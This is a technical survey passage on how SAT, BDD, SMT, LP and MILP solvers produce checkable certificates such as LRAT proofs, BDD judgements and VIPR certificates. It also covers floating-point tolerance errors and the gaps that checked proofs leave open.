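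A verified checker no longer has to be slower than an unverified one. Philipp describes an LRAT checker, written and proved correct by AI agents, that matches the fastest unverified checker on one processor thread and beats it on eight. Several threads can check different RUP steps at once because a RUP step with hints depends only on the clauses listed in its hints. A theorem shows that the formula is unsatisfiable if all the checks succeed. A RAT step depends on the whole current set of clauses, so if a proof contains any RAT steps, the checker processes all its steps in sequence.

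Checking speed also depends on the proof format the solver writes. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) say in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving the problem, but that LRAT checking is much faster. This can change which solver is the better choice. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) found that their solver CaDiCaL was slower than their solver Kissat, but that producing and checking a proof took much less time in total with CaDiCaL.

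### The proof rules of the SAT Competition

In 2023 the organisers of the SAT Competition began letting participants choose among several verified checkers. In 2025, according to Codel and colleagues, the choices were cake_lpr, GRAT, and VeriPB combined with CakePB, which also supports constraints that count true literals. A solver had 5,000 seconds per problem, and the checking programs had 45,000. If checking ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. The organisers disqualified solvers for giving an incorrect solution or for reporting "unsatisfiable" on a problem with a known solution.

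Memory also caused trouble. The main track allowed 30 gigabytes, compared with the 128 that developers were used to, and several runs crashed when they tried to allocate 20 gigabytes. Some failed while reading huge problems and others while checking big proofs.

The 2026 SAT Competition kept its proof requirement. Its *Output Format* requires every solver in the main track to write its proof to a file, and adds the checker for substitution redundancy to the list of verified tools. Under *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a solver cannot win an award if its chosen checker finds a proof incorrect. *Competition Tracks* provides a separate experimental track for techniques that cannot yet produce certificates, but a solver there wins an award only if it outperforms one of the top three in the main track. The organisers also created categories for AI-generated solvers, with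 the same proof requirement in the main track.

Solvers in the parallel track, which run on many processor cores, must supply solutions for satisfiable problems but need not prove their "unsatisfiable" answers. Many solver processes exchange learned clauses, so a single proof has to combine the work of all of them. One remedy is to check each clause while the solver runs, without storing a complete proof. The research group SAtRes entered a version of its parallel solver with such real-time checking in 2026. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that this version performed significantly worse than the group's winning entry. The two versions also used different underlying solvers, so the result does not show how much of the difference was due to checking. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) summarises separate experiments in which replacing unverified real-time checking with a formally verified checker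 increased running time by less than 20%.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A checked proof shows that the clauses the checker read have no solution, but not that those clauses express the user's question. Suppose an engineer's problem consists of clauses 1 to 3 of the example, which are all true when a and b are true. If the translator adds clause 4 by mistake, the solver will report "unsatisfiable" and the two-line proof above will pass every correct checker.

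Users sometimes deliberately add unproved clauses to a proof. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes a search that combined a SAT solver with a program that added clauses during the run to exclude cases already dealt with. These clauses did not follow from the original formula, so the researchers entered them in the DRAT proof as "trusted additions". The checker confirms the other steps, but the conclusion also depends on the program that supplied the additions.

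The checker must also read the file correctly. If it loses a minus sign, it may refute a different formula from the one that the engineer wrote. In SHRUTI, this part belongs to the hand-written code. Philipp instead states the theorem about the bytes b of the input file:

accepted ⇒ there is a formula f such that parse(b) = f and f is unsatisfiable.

Here "parse" is a verified program that turns bytes into clauses according to a written grammar. The user still has to trust that the grammar describes the file format correctly.

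A checker can check a proof correctly and still print the wrong verdict. Philipp's team of AI agents tested one version of the checker by deliberately introducing faults. One fault swapped the commands for accepting and rejecting a proof. The altered program printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, but it still passed formal verification because the theorem did not cover the printed verdict. Philipp extended the theorem to cover the choice of verdict, but the few lines that print the text are still trusted without proof.

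Users must still trust the software and hardware underneath a checker. Philipp's fast checker depends on the Rust compiler and parts of the tool that verified it. Users of cake_lpr don't have to trust a compiler, but they still rely on the operating system to deliver the right file and the processor to execute the instructions correctly.

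## Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that records a formula's value under every assignment, whereas a SAT solver looks for one assignment that makes the formula true. Paulson (2022), in *BDDs in HOL*, dates BDDs to 1986 and explains that engineers first used them to prove that circuits such as adders met their specifications. A BDD program can immediately check whether two finished diagrams represent the same function, but it does not produce anything like a SAT solver's list of learned clauses while building them.

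### One diagram for each function

The construction starts from a fixed order of the variables. If x is the first variable of a formula f, then

f = (x ∧ f₁) ∨ (¬x ∧ f₀),

where f₁ is f with x set to true and f₀ is f with x set to false. The diagram of f has a node for x, with one arrow to the diagram of f₁ and another to the diagram of f₀. The construction splits these on the next variable and continues until only the constants true and false remain. They become two leaves, 1 and 0.

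With n variables the full tree has 2ⁿ paths, but two rules often shrink it:

1. If both arrows of a node lead to the same place, remove the node, because its variable makes no difference there.
2. If two nodes test the same variable and their arrows lead to the same places, merge them.

The result is a reduced ordered BDD, which is what most authors mean by "BDD".

Take p ⇒ q, with p before q. If p is false, the formula is true whatever q is, so the node for q on that side disappears. If p is true, the formula has the value of q. Two nodes remain:

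- p: if false, go to leaf 1; if true, go to q.
- q: if false, go to leaf 0; if true, go to leaf 1.

The formula ¬q ⇒ ¬p has the same diagram as p ⇒ q, because both are true when p is false and have the value of q when p is true. The formula q ⇒ p has a different diagram, in which a false p leads to a test of q. The assignment with p false and q true leads to different leaves in the diagrams of p ⇒ q and q ⇒ p, so it is a counterexample to their equivalence.

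For a fixed variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, a property called canonicity. The proof is by induction on the number of variables. Suppose the property holds for all functions of the variables after x, and let f be a function of x and those variables. If f₀ and f₁ are the same function, they have the same diagram. A node for x would then have two arrows to the same place, which the first rule forbids, so the diagram of f is the diagram of f₀. If f₀ and f₁ differ, the diagram of f must begin with a node for x whose arrows lead to the unique diagrams of f₀ and f₁. The order matters because putting q first gives p ⇒ q a different diagram, one that begins with a test of q.

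BDD programs use canonicity by storing every node in a "unique table". *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (Bryant and Heule, 2021) explains that the program looks up a node's variable and two targets in this table before creating the node, so it never stores the same node twice. Two formulas are then equivalent exactly when their diagrams start at the same memory address. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its diagram is leaf 0, and valid exactly when its diagram is leaf 1.

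The computational work is in building the diagrams, which can become very large. An exclusive-or of k variables needs only 2k + 1 nodes under any variable order, but Bryant proved in his original paper that BDDs cannot handle binary multiplication efficiently.

### Why the result carries no evidence

A BDD program starts with the diagrams of single variables and combines them. To compute u ∧ v, it splits both diagrams on the earliest variable, conjoins the two "true" sides, then the two "false" sides, and joins the two results with a new node. An operation cache stores each intermediate result so that the program does not compute it again.

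For the four clauses of the previous section, the conjunction of a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ b gives the diagram of b, and the conjunction of a ∨ ¬b and ¬a ∨ ¬b gives the diagram of ¬b. The conjunction of these two diagrams is leaf 0, so the clauses are unsatisfiable. The output is only the address of that leaf, which is no better as evidence than the word "unsatisfiable" alone. Any other diagram would have a path to leaf 1, which would give a solution to test.

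A small error in memory management can therefore produce a false verdict. Suppose the program has computed a ∧ ¬a and cached the result, leaf 0, under the addresses of the diagrams for a and ¬a. The garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, later deletes the node for a, and the program reuses its address for b. If the old cache entry remains, a request for b ∧ ¬a returns leaf 0, although the formula is true when b is true and a is false. Leaf 0 is a well-formed diagram, so inspecting it would not reveal the error.

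Model checking chains many such operations together. A model checker explores the possible states of a system to decide whether the system has a stated property. If the variables in s describe a state, a BDD over them can represent a whole set of states. Let B(s) mean that s is an initial state and R(u, s) that the system can move from u to s. The states reachable in at most i steps are then

S₀(s) = B(s) and Sᵢ₊₁(s) = Sᵢ(s) ∨ ∃u (Sᵢ(u) ∧ R(u, s)).

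The iteration stops when Sᵢ₊₁ and Sᵢ have the same diagram. Paulson recalls that all 32 steps for the peg solitaire puzzle took a few hours on a 500 MHz computer. If any operation loses a state, the model checker may miss a violation and report that the property holds.

### A model checker as a proof step in PVS

*An Integration of Model Checking with Automated Proof Checking* (Rajan, Shankar and Srivas, 1995) adds an existing BDD-based model checker to the theorem prover PVS. The model checker accepts formulas of the propositional mu-calculus, a logic that can define sets by iteration, such as the set of reachable states. PVS translates a goal into this logic by replacing every finite type with Boolean variables. For example, a signal with the values "ready" and "wait" becomes one variable x₂, and "the signal is ready" becomes ¬x₂. PVS runs the translation and the model checking as a single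 proof step and accepts the result without checking it.

Rajan and colleagues based their main example on a problem in verifying the AAMP5, a commercial processor with almost half a million transistors. The AAMP5 was too large for a model checker alone, so they used a small processor with a three-stage pipeline. They wanted to prove that the processor eventually loads the next instruction even if memory responds slowly. They reduced the program counter to one bit, which records whether the counter still has its initial value, and left out the memory except for its control signals. They used PVS to prove that the reduced model matched the processor in the required ways, and used the model checker on the reduced model. They acknowledged that they had not proved that matching in these ways allows a property to carry over from the reduced model to the processor, but said that PVS could prove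 this too.

This method adds the translator and the entire model checker to the trusted base, and the resulting theorems carry no mark of it.

### BDD operations as inferences in HOL

*Binary decision diagrams as a HOL Derived Rule* (Harrison, 1995) instead adapts the BDD algorithm so that the HOL kernel proves every step, which keeps a faulty cache from producing a false theorem.

This protection was expensive. *Re: Difficulties with large terms* (Harrison, 1995), a message to a mailing list for HOL users, gives running times on four test circuits. The table shows how many times longer each version took than a C program:

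| Nodes in the diagram | Ordinary ML program | HOL rule, modified kernel | HOL rule, original kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425 | 23 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 1,784 | 11 | 910 | 4,900 |
| 5,471 | 9 | 440 | 6,400 |
| 11,251 | 11 | 470 | 12,600 |

With the original kernel, the running time grew with the square of the number of nodes. Kernel rules must confirm that the formulas in two theorems match, and they did this by going through both formulas in full each time. Harrison made the growth linear by adding a quick equality test to two of these rules, which was a small change to the trusted kernel.

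According to Amjad, a project that added BDDs to Coq reported similar slowdowns. Amjad concludes that the slowness of checking BDD proofs has largely kept provers with an LCF kernel from using BDDs internally as untrusted components.

### Judgements in HolBddLib

Mike Gordon's library HolBddLib keeps the fast C program and protects everything built on top of it. Gordon, in *Programming Combinations of Deduction and BDD-Based Symbolic Calculation*, introduces a second kind of protected object beside the theorem, the representation judgement

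ρ t ↦ b.

It means that b is the BDD of the formula t, where ρ assigns a BDD variable to each variable of t and thereby fixes the order. A judgement can also carry assumptions. As with theorems, only a fixed set of functions can create judgements. One of them takes

ρ t₁ ↦ b₁ and ρ t₂ ↦ b₂

and returns

ρ (t₁ ∧ t₂) ↦ (b₁ AND b₂).

Here ∧ is a symbol in the formula, and AND is an operation of BuDDy, a BDD package written in C. Another rule uses ordinary proof. If HOL has proved t₁ = t₂, then a judgement about t₁ also holds for t₂.

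To prove that p ⇒ q and ¬q ⇒ ¬p are equivalent, the user derives a judgement for each formula and gets the same diagram b for both. The rule for equality then yields leaf 1 for the whole statement. The function TermBddOracle turns any judgement with leaf 1 into a HOL theorem and tags it as coming from an oracle.

Users can program a model checker from these rules. Gordon's version uses a theorem, proved in HOL, that if Sᵢ and Sᵢ₊₁ are equal, Sᵢ contains every reachable state. A program that stops too early cannot prove the two sets equal, so it produces no theorem about the reachable states. In PVS, the same mistake inside the model checker could produce a false theorem.

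Gordon tested the method on a river-crossing puzzle in which n missionaries and n cannibals share a boat for k people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. BDDs settled all cases with n and k below 16, and ordinary proof covered the rest. Together they gave one theorem for all n and k: the puzzle has a solution exactly when

k > 1 ∧ n > 0 ∧ (k < 4 ⇒ n < 2k).

Gordon states that the guarantee requires BuDDy and its ML interface to be correct. He considered the judgement rules simple enough to be "obviously sound" and left a formal proof of their soundness for later. Paulson describes the design as a second kernel for BDDs, joined to the HOL kernel by an oracle. The protected judgements make the trusted base smaller than in PVS because they remove the model-checking algorithm from it. The tag only marks which theorems depend on BuDDy. If BuDDy had the cache error described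 above, it would return leaf 0 for b ∧ ¬a and leaf 1 for its negation, and TermBddOracle would issue the false theorem ¬(b ∧ ¬a).

Gordon expected good efficiency because BuDDy does the heavy computation and the slower HOL code only directs it, but he called for more case studies. Amjad (2004) provided a substantial one, a model checker for the mu-calculus in which HOL proof justifies every step of the algorithm, and reported no "unacceptable performance penalty". Gordon (2002) recounts in *HolBddLib Version 2 Documentation* that Amjad's results persuaded him to drop his other experimental links between HOL and BDDs and keep only the judgements.

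### Verified packages

A proof about the BDD package itself would close the remaining gap in Gordon's design. Several researchers have verified parts of BDD algorithms in theorem provers. Julius Michaelis, Maximilian Haslbeck, Peter Lammich and Lars Hupel built and verified a complete package in Isabelle that users can run. Their proof relates operations on pointers in memory to operations on Boolean functions, so it covers errors such as stale addresses. As with the verified solver IsaSAT, users still have to trust the code generator and the compiler.

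### A clausal proof for each operation

BDD operations can also leave evidence that an independent program can check. Jussila, Sinz and Biere (2006), in *Extended Resolution Proofs for Symbolic SAT Solving with Quantification*, built a BDD-based SAT solver that writes such proofs. For every node, the solver introduces a new variable as an abbreviation for the function that the node represents. For the diagram of p ⇒ q, let v stand for the node that tests q and u for the node that tests p:

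v ⇔ q and u ⇔ (p ∧ v) ∨ ¬p.

As clauses, these definitions include ¬q ∨ v, p ∨ u and ¬p ∨ ¬v ∨ u, which a DRAT or LRAT checker accepts under the RAT rule. Suppose the problem contains the clause ¬p ∨ q, which is p ⇒ q in clausal form, and the solver has to prove that u is true in every solution. The checker assumes that u is false. Then p ∨ u makes p true, ¬p ∨ ¬v ∨ u makes v false, and ¬q ∨ v makes q false. This contradicts ¬p ∨ q, so the checker accepts u.

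When the solver conjoins the diagrams rooted at nodes r and s to get one rooted at t, it also proves the clause ¬r ∨ ¬s ∨ t. The proof takes at most two steps because it uses the clauses already proved for the smaller conjunctions. The clause ensures that if r and s hold in every solution, t does too. If the final diagram is leaf 0, the solver has derived the empty clause.

These clauses state only that r and s together imply t. The solver never proves the converse, so a faulty diagram that allows too many assignments passes the check. Such a diagram is an over-approximation and cannot cause a false "unsatisfiable". The stale cache entry could cause one, but here the checker would reject the proof. The cache stores a proof step with each result, and the step in the stale entry concerns the deleted node's variable, so the new conjunction does not follow from it.

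Bryant and Heule extended the method so that the solver can eliminate any variable by existential quantification, not just the one at the top of a diagram. After the BDD package eliminates a variable, their solver TBSAT checks that the old diagram implies the new one and writes a proof of this, rather than recording how the package did it. If the check fails, the package contains an error and the solver stops.

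TBSAT uses a modified version of BuDDy, the package that Gordon had to trust. Bryant and Heule report a memory overhead of a factor of 1.35. On formulas that compute the parity of the same n inputs in two different orders, TBSAT reached n = 9,750 within 1,000 seconds. It wrote a proof of over 419 million clauses, which the checker confirmed in 256 seconds. TBSAT could solve larger cases, but their proofs exceeded the checker's capacity. The clause-learning solver Kissat reached at most n = 46 in the same time. These results show that BDDs keep their advantage on such problems even when the solver has to produce proofs, although TBSAT is not especially good as a general-purpose solver and depends heavily on a suitable order of operations.

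Clausal proofs show that a set of clauses is unsatisfiable, while a model checker typically claims that every reachable state has some property P. For this claim, the final set of states S can itself serve as evidence. It suffices to confirm three statements for all states s and s′:

- B(s) ⇒ S(s)
- S(s) ∧ R(s, s′) ⇒ S(s′)
- S(s) ⇒ P(s)

If B, R and P contain no quantifiers, the negation of each statement is an ordinary SAT problem, and a proof-producing solver can decide it without repeating the iteration. If a BDD error has removed a reachable state from S, either an initial state is missing or some step leads out of S, so one of the first two statements fails. A claim that something eventually happens, such as the next instruction being loaded in the PVS example, needs more complex evidence because it concerns whole sequences of states.

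## SMT, linear and mixed-integer solvers

SAT solvers and BDDs work with variables that are true or false. A neural network multiplies and adds numbers, so a violation query about it contains inequalities such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. SMT, LP and MILP solvers accept such inequalities, and their evidence that no solution exists must cover arithmetic as well as logic. For linear inequalities, that evidence can be a list of multipliers for combining the constraints into a contradiction.

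### The loop inside an SMT solver

Most SMT solvers combine a SAT solver, the SAT core, with a separate theory solver for each theory. Take the formula

x₁ ≥ 3 ∧ (x₁ ≤ 1 ∨ x₂ ≥ 2) ∧ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4.

The SMT solver replaces the four inequalities, from left to right, by the true/false variables a, b, c and d. The SAT core then works on a ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ d:

1. The SAT core sets a, b and d to true. The theory solver for linear arithmetic finds that x₁ ≥ 3 and x₁ ≤ 1 contradict each other, and returns the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b.
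2. With this clause, the SAT core has to make b false and c true. The theory solver finds that x₁ ≥ 3, x₂ ≥ 2 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 contradict each other, and returns ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d.
3. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable".

If the theory solver had found values for x₁ and x₂ that fit the SAT core's choices, those values would have been a solution.

The clauses that the theory solver returns are called theory lemmas. They are true for all values of the numbers, but only because of what the inequalities mean, and the SAT core treats a and b as unrelated variables.

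A proof of unsatisfiability therefore needs a justification for every theory lemma, as well as the SAT solver's clausal proof. Suppose the formula lacked its last inequality and the theory solver wrongly returned ¬a ∨ ¬c. The SAT core would report "unsatisfiable", although x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 is a solution. A DRAT checker that took the lemmas as given would accept the proof.

### Proof formats and their coverage

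SMT solvers have no common proof format comparable to DRAT, partly because each theory needs its own proof rules. Alethe, which began as the format of the solver veriT, is an attempt at one. According to *Alethe* (2021), the format covered a logic with quantifiers, uninterpreted functions, and linear arithmetic over integers and reals. Both Isabelle and Coq could check Alethe proofs. The solver CVC4 used a different format, LFSC, so its proofs had to be translated before Coq could check them.

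Coq users can check solver proofs with SMTCoq, a checker proved sound in Coq. Isabelle instead replays each step of the solver's proof through its kernel. It did this first for Z3, and *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) cites a success rate of more than 90% in one benchmark. When replay fails, the user knows that the solver found a proof but still has to write one by hand.

CVC4's successor, cvc5, can write proofs in its own format, CPC, which has more than 662 rules for arithmetic, strings, quantifiers and other theories. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that translates these proofs into Lean step by step and submits the result to Lean's kernel for checking. The tool supports about 200 of the rules, or 30%. The share of proofs it can check may be higher or lower, since solvers use some rules far more often than others.

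*crush* (2026) measures coverage more directly by testing Lean tools on verification conditions, the formulas that must be valid for a program to be correct. Replaying Alethe proofs alone proved 241 conditions, and Lean-SMT proved 431. The *crush* tool proved 693 by adding a second method, which can find a Lean proof even when the solver's certificate is incomplete. Replay usually failed because cvc5 had concluded "unsatisfiable" but could not write the whole proof in Alethe.

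### Soundness bugs in Z3 and cvc5

Users who cannot check a solver's proof have to rely on the solver, and fuzzing still finds errors in the leading ones. *Once4All* (2025) tested Z3 and cvc5 with formula generators written by a language model. The developers confirmed 43 bugs, including 35 crashes and four soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5. Three of the Z3 bugs, not necessarily the soundness bugs, had been in the solver for over six years.

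A later six-month campaign, *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), found 19 confirmed bugs of all types in cvc5 and 18 in Z3. In one case, Z3 returned "satisfiable" for a formula that mixed integer arithmetic with a cosine, but the values it supplied did not satisfy the formula. A user can catch this kind of error by substituting the values into the formula, but cannot catch a false "unsatisfiable" that way.

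These bug counts do not transfer directly to neural network verification. Eleven of the bugs reported in *Once4All* involved theories that were new or specific to one solver, whereas queries about ReLU networks need only linear arithmetic, one of the oldest theories.

### The Farkas lemma

In the example above, the second lemma has a short proof. Adding x₁ ≥ 3, x₂ ≥ 2 and −x₁ − x₂ ≥ −4 gives 0 ≥ 1. The Farkas lemma states that every unsatisfiable set of linear inequalities has a proof of this kind. Let the matrix A and the vector b describe the constraints Ax ≥ b over real numbers. They have no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0, one for each constraint, such that

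Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy > 0.

The checker needs only the easy half of the lemma. If some x satisfied all the constraints, then

0 = (Aᵀy)ᵀx = yᵀ(Ax) ≥ yᵀb > 0,

which is impossible. The harder half, that suitable multipliers always exist, ensures that the solver can find evidence.

A weighted sum of constraints can prove either a contradiction or a new inequality. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses both kinds of certificate for neural networks, with multipliers stored as exact fractions.

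LP solvers already compute multipliers, but usually in floating point. If the exact multiplier is 1/3, the solver may return 0.333333. The sum Aᵀy is then almost 0 but not exactly 0, so the argument above no longer applies.

### A bound that holds for any multipliers

Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, showed how to obtain a rigorous result from approximate multipliers. Suppose an LP solver minimises cᵀx subject to

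Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u.

Take any vector y and let r = c − Aᵀy be the part of c that the multipliers fail to reproduce. Since c = Aᵀy + r, every x that satisfies the constraints also satisfies

cᵀx = yᵀ(Ax) + rᵀx = bᵀy + Σ rⱼxⱼ.

Each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, so rⱼxⱼ is smallest at one of these two ends. Therefore

cᵀx ≥ bᵀy + Σ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ).

The derivation doesn't depend on how y was computed, so nobody has to trust the LP solver. If a bug makes the solver return poor multipliers, the bound will be low but still true. For constraints of the form Ax ≥ b, the same argument works if y has no negative entries, and the checker can replace any negative entry with 0.

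For example, let the task be to minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to 3x₁ + x₂ = 2, with both variables between 0 and 10. The minimum is 2/3, and the ideal multiplier is 1/3. Suppose the solver returns 0.334. Then bᵀy is 0.668, which is above the true minimum, so a user who took it as a lower bound would be wrong. The remainder is r = (−0.002, 0.666), and the formula gives

0.668 + min(0, −0.02) + min(0, 6.66) = 0.648,

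which is correct and only slightly too low. If x₁ could be as large as 1,000, the same multiplier would give −1.332. The method therefore needs finite bounds on the variables, preferably tight ones.

To prove that constraints have no solution, the checker sets c = 0. Every solution would then have cᵀx = 0, so a lower bound above 0 is a contradiction.

Rounding errors in the check itself must not invalidate its result. The checker can compute with exact fractions or use directed rounding, in which the processor always rounds down or always rounds up. With directed rounding, it computes each rⱼ twice, rounding once down and once up, to get an interval that contains the exact value. It then multiplies both ends of the interval by lⱼ and uⱼ and takes the smallest product, rounding every product and sum down. The multipliers need no correction, because y may be any vector and every floating-point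 number is an exact fraction.

If A, b or c contains a decimal such as 0.1, which has no exact binary form, a checker that uses the rounded value proves a bound for a slightly different problem.

### Linear programs in the proof of the Kepler conjecture

The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was too long to check by hand, relied on certificates of this kind. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Ferguson and Hales proved it in 1998 with extensive use of computers. Their proof reduces the possible counterexamples to a list of graphs. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) explains that the proof then builds a linear program for each graph and shows that the program is infeasible. Two kinds of graph are exceptions because they belong to the densest packings.

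In 1998, a C program generated the linear programs, and the commercial solver CPLEX solved them. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, which concerns a related problem, points out that the algorithms in CPLEX or its free counterpart GLPK need not be trusted. Both solvers return multipliers, and a short lemma, which Steven Obua proved in Isabelle, corrects for the imprecision in these multipliers.

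Obua also defined the translation from graphs to linear programs in Isabelle, so the kernel checked both the translation and the result. His linear programs used only the basic constraints of the original proof, and according to *The Strong Dodecahedral Conjecture and Fejes Toth's Conjecture on Sphere Packings* (2011), they eliminated about 92% of the graphs. Solovyev later made formally checking a linear program about as fast as solving it without verification. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) presents the completed proof, in HOL Light and Isabelle, with GLPK as the external solver.

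The multipliers refute one graph at a time, so the proof also needs a complete list of graphs. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow verified the program that produces the list. MILP solvers similarly split a problem into cases and have to refute every one.

### Branch and bound

A MILP solver begins by dropping the requirement that certain variables be whole numbers. This leaves an ordinary LP, the LP relaxation. If its best solution happens to be whole where it should be, the problem is solved. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two. Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, gives a small example:

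minimise 2x₁ + 3x₂ subject to 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4, where x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1.

1. The relaxation has its minimum of 3.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, so the solver branches on x₂.
2. If x₂ ≤ 0, the constraint requires 3x₁ ≥ 4, but x₁ is at most 1. The relaxation is infeasible, and the solver closes this case.
3. If x₂ ≥ 1, the minimum of the relaxation is 13/3. The objective can only take whole values, so it is at least 5. The solution x₁ = x₂ = 1 reaches 5, so the solver closes this case too.

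A closed case is a leaf of the search tree. For a violation query, the solver can search for any solution, and proving that none exists requires every leaf to be infeasible. It can also minimise the difference between the scores of two labels and prove that the minimum is not negative.

*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) points out that a branch-and-bound solver may branch on any variable and visit the cases in any order without affecting correctness, but the decisions that close a leaf are critical.

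### Tolerances and wrong answers

Nearly all MILP solvers make critical decisions in floating point, with tolerances to absorb rounding errors. The open-source solver SCIP has a default feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so it accepts small constraint violations and treats a value such as 0.9999999 as the integer 1. A small deviation can have a large effect when a constraint multiplies a 0/1 variable by a large number, as the big-M encoding of a neural network may do.

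These tolerances are harmless for many industrial problems, because the data are imprecise anyway and a nearly optimal plan is good enough. But verification depends on whether an exact solution exists, and a nearly feasible one doesn't count. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Cook, Koch and colleagues, describes a chip-design problem, alu10_7, in which a solution would be a counterexample to the design. The problem has no solution by construction. SCIP 2.1 and CPLEX 12.3 nevertheless returned "optimal" values of 83, 84 and 91 under different settings, because they accepted solutions that violated the constraints by less than the tolerance.

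That error is a false alarm, but solvers can also miss solutions that exist. CPLEX 12.2 reported that the problem ns2122603 was infeasible, and the people who compiled a standard problem library accepted the result. CPLEX quickly found a solution when one group of simplifications was switched off. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs* contains a small model, suggested by Neumaier and Shcherbina, on which many solvers failed. Exactly one point satisfies its constraints, and that point is far from the solution of the relaxation. Tight upper bounds on the variables usually prevent the failure.

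Hoen and Gleixner checked the leaves of SCIP's search trees in exact arithmetic to find out how often individual decisions are wrong. SCIP made no wrong decisions on 55 of 57 numerically easy problems. On 50 problems chosen for their numerical difficulty, it made none on 25, and none on 27 when the variables and constraints were reordered. It made wrong decisions at about 0.0002% of the leaves in the easy set and 0.005% in the difficult set.

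Even one wrongly closed leaf can make the final result wrong. On the problem AIM-200, SCIP wrongly closed one of 7,414 leaves as infeasible and then reported that the problem had no solution, although its true minimum is 200. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ removed many of the slightly invalid solutions in the study, but it also made the search trees larger, which gave SCIP more chances to make errors. The study covered only plain branch and bound, and full solvers use further techniques that can also go wrong.

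### Cuts, presolve and missing certificates

One of these techniques adds cuts, which are inequalities that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. In Szeider's example, the constraints imply 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 3.5. The left side is always a whole number, so the solver can round 3.5 up to 4. A rounding error in deriving a cut can make it slightly too strong and exclude a valid solution.

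Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins. It removes redundant constraints, tightens bounds and fixes variables whose values follow from the rest. CPLEX users had to disable presolve to find the solution of ns2122603.

A full certificate would have to justify every cut, every presolve step and every closed leaf. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes that most solvers provide no output for checking their results. The obstacle is partly commercial, since most customers are satisfied with approximate answers and recording a proof takes time. It is also technical, since a solver that closes a leaf because of a tolerance may have no exact argument to record. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) concludes that floating-point solvers cannot by design produce independently verifiable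 certificates. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi do return approximate multipliers for a single LP, but not a proof for the whole search.

### Exact SCIP and VIPR certificates

SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, was the first version to offer users an exact mode for MILP problems. The mode builds on a hybrid method that Cook and colleagues developed because using exact arithmetic throughout would make the search very slow. SCIP solves each relaxation in floating point and turns the result into a safe bound, following Neumaier and Shcherbina. It calls an exact LP solver when the safe bound fails and in certain other cases, such as when a floating-point solution is nearly integral.

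The exact mode can write a certificate in a format called VIPR (Verified Integer Programming Result). The certificate states the problem, gives the best solution if there is one, and lists derived constraints. Four rules are enough:

- A weighted sum of earlier constraints, with suitable signs, is a new constraint.
- If the left side of a constraint can only be whole, the right side may be rounded to a whole number.
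- A branching condition such as x₂ ≤ 0 may enter as an assumption.
- If a constraint holds both for x₂ ≤ 0 and for x₂ ≥ 1, it holds without either assumption.

In the first case of the example, combining 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 0 with multipliers 1, 3 and 2 gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1. In the second case, adding 2/3 of 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 to 5/3 of x₂ ≥ 1 gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 13/3, and the right-hand side rounds up to 5. The last rule combines the two cases. A certificate that a problem has no solution must reach a contradiction at every leaf, as in the first case.

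Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with default SCIP on a standard library of problems, running each problem three times with a two-hour limit. The exact mode finished 161 runs, default SCIP finished 342, and a reduced version of SCIP, without the techniques that the exact mode lacks, finished 235. They put the exact mode's slowdown at a factor of three to four against the reduced version and about ten against default SCIP, with wide variation between problems.

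Certificates add further to the running time. In *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023), writing, completing and checking them added 57.7% on average over 49 problems. Checking is the faster part, and *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016), which introduced VIPR, found that it took much less time than solving.

SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode* warns that the solver's certificates are incomplete when cuts are on, which is the default. A separate program has to complete them. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) explains how this works for a related technique. SCIP writes an approximate weighted sum together with the current variable bounds, and the program uses the bounds to absorb the rounding error. Users don't have to trust this program, just as they don't have to trust the hints in LRAT.

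The other gap is presolve, because the certificate covers only the problem that remains afterwards. An error in presolve would go unnoticed. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) shows how to certify many presolve steps, but only for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. The MILP encoding of a ReLU network also contains real-valued variables, so this method does not cover it.

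Szeider's tool Vorc avoids the need for an exact solver. It runs its own branch and bound and gets approximate multipliers from Gurobi at each step. It converts them into simple fractions, uses the variable bounds to correct any remaining difference, and keeps the result only if it passes an exact check. On 223 library problems with a one-hour limit, Vorc certified 21 and exact SCIP 33, with seven in common. Neither tool certified the other 176. Certificates can also be very large. For one problem, SCIP's took up 4.8 gigabytes and Vorc's about one.

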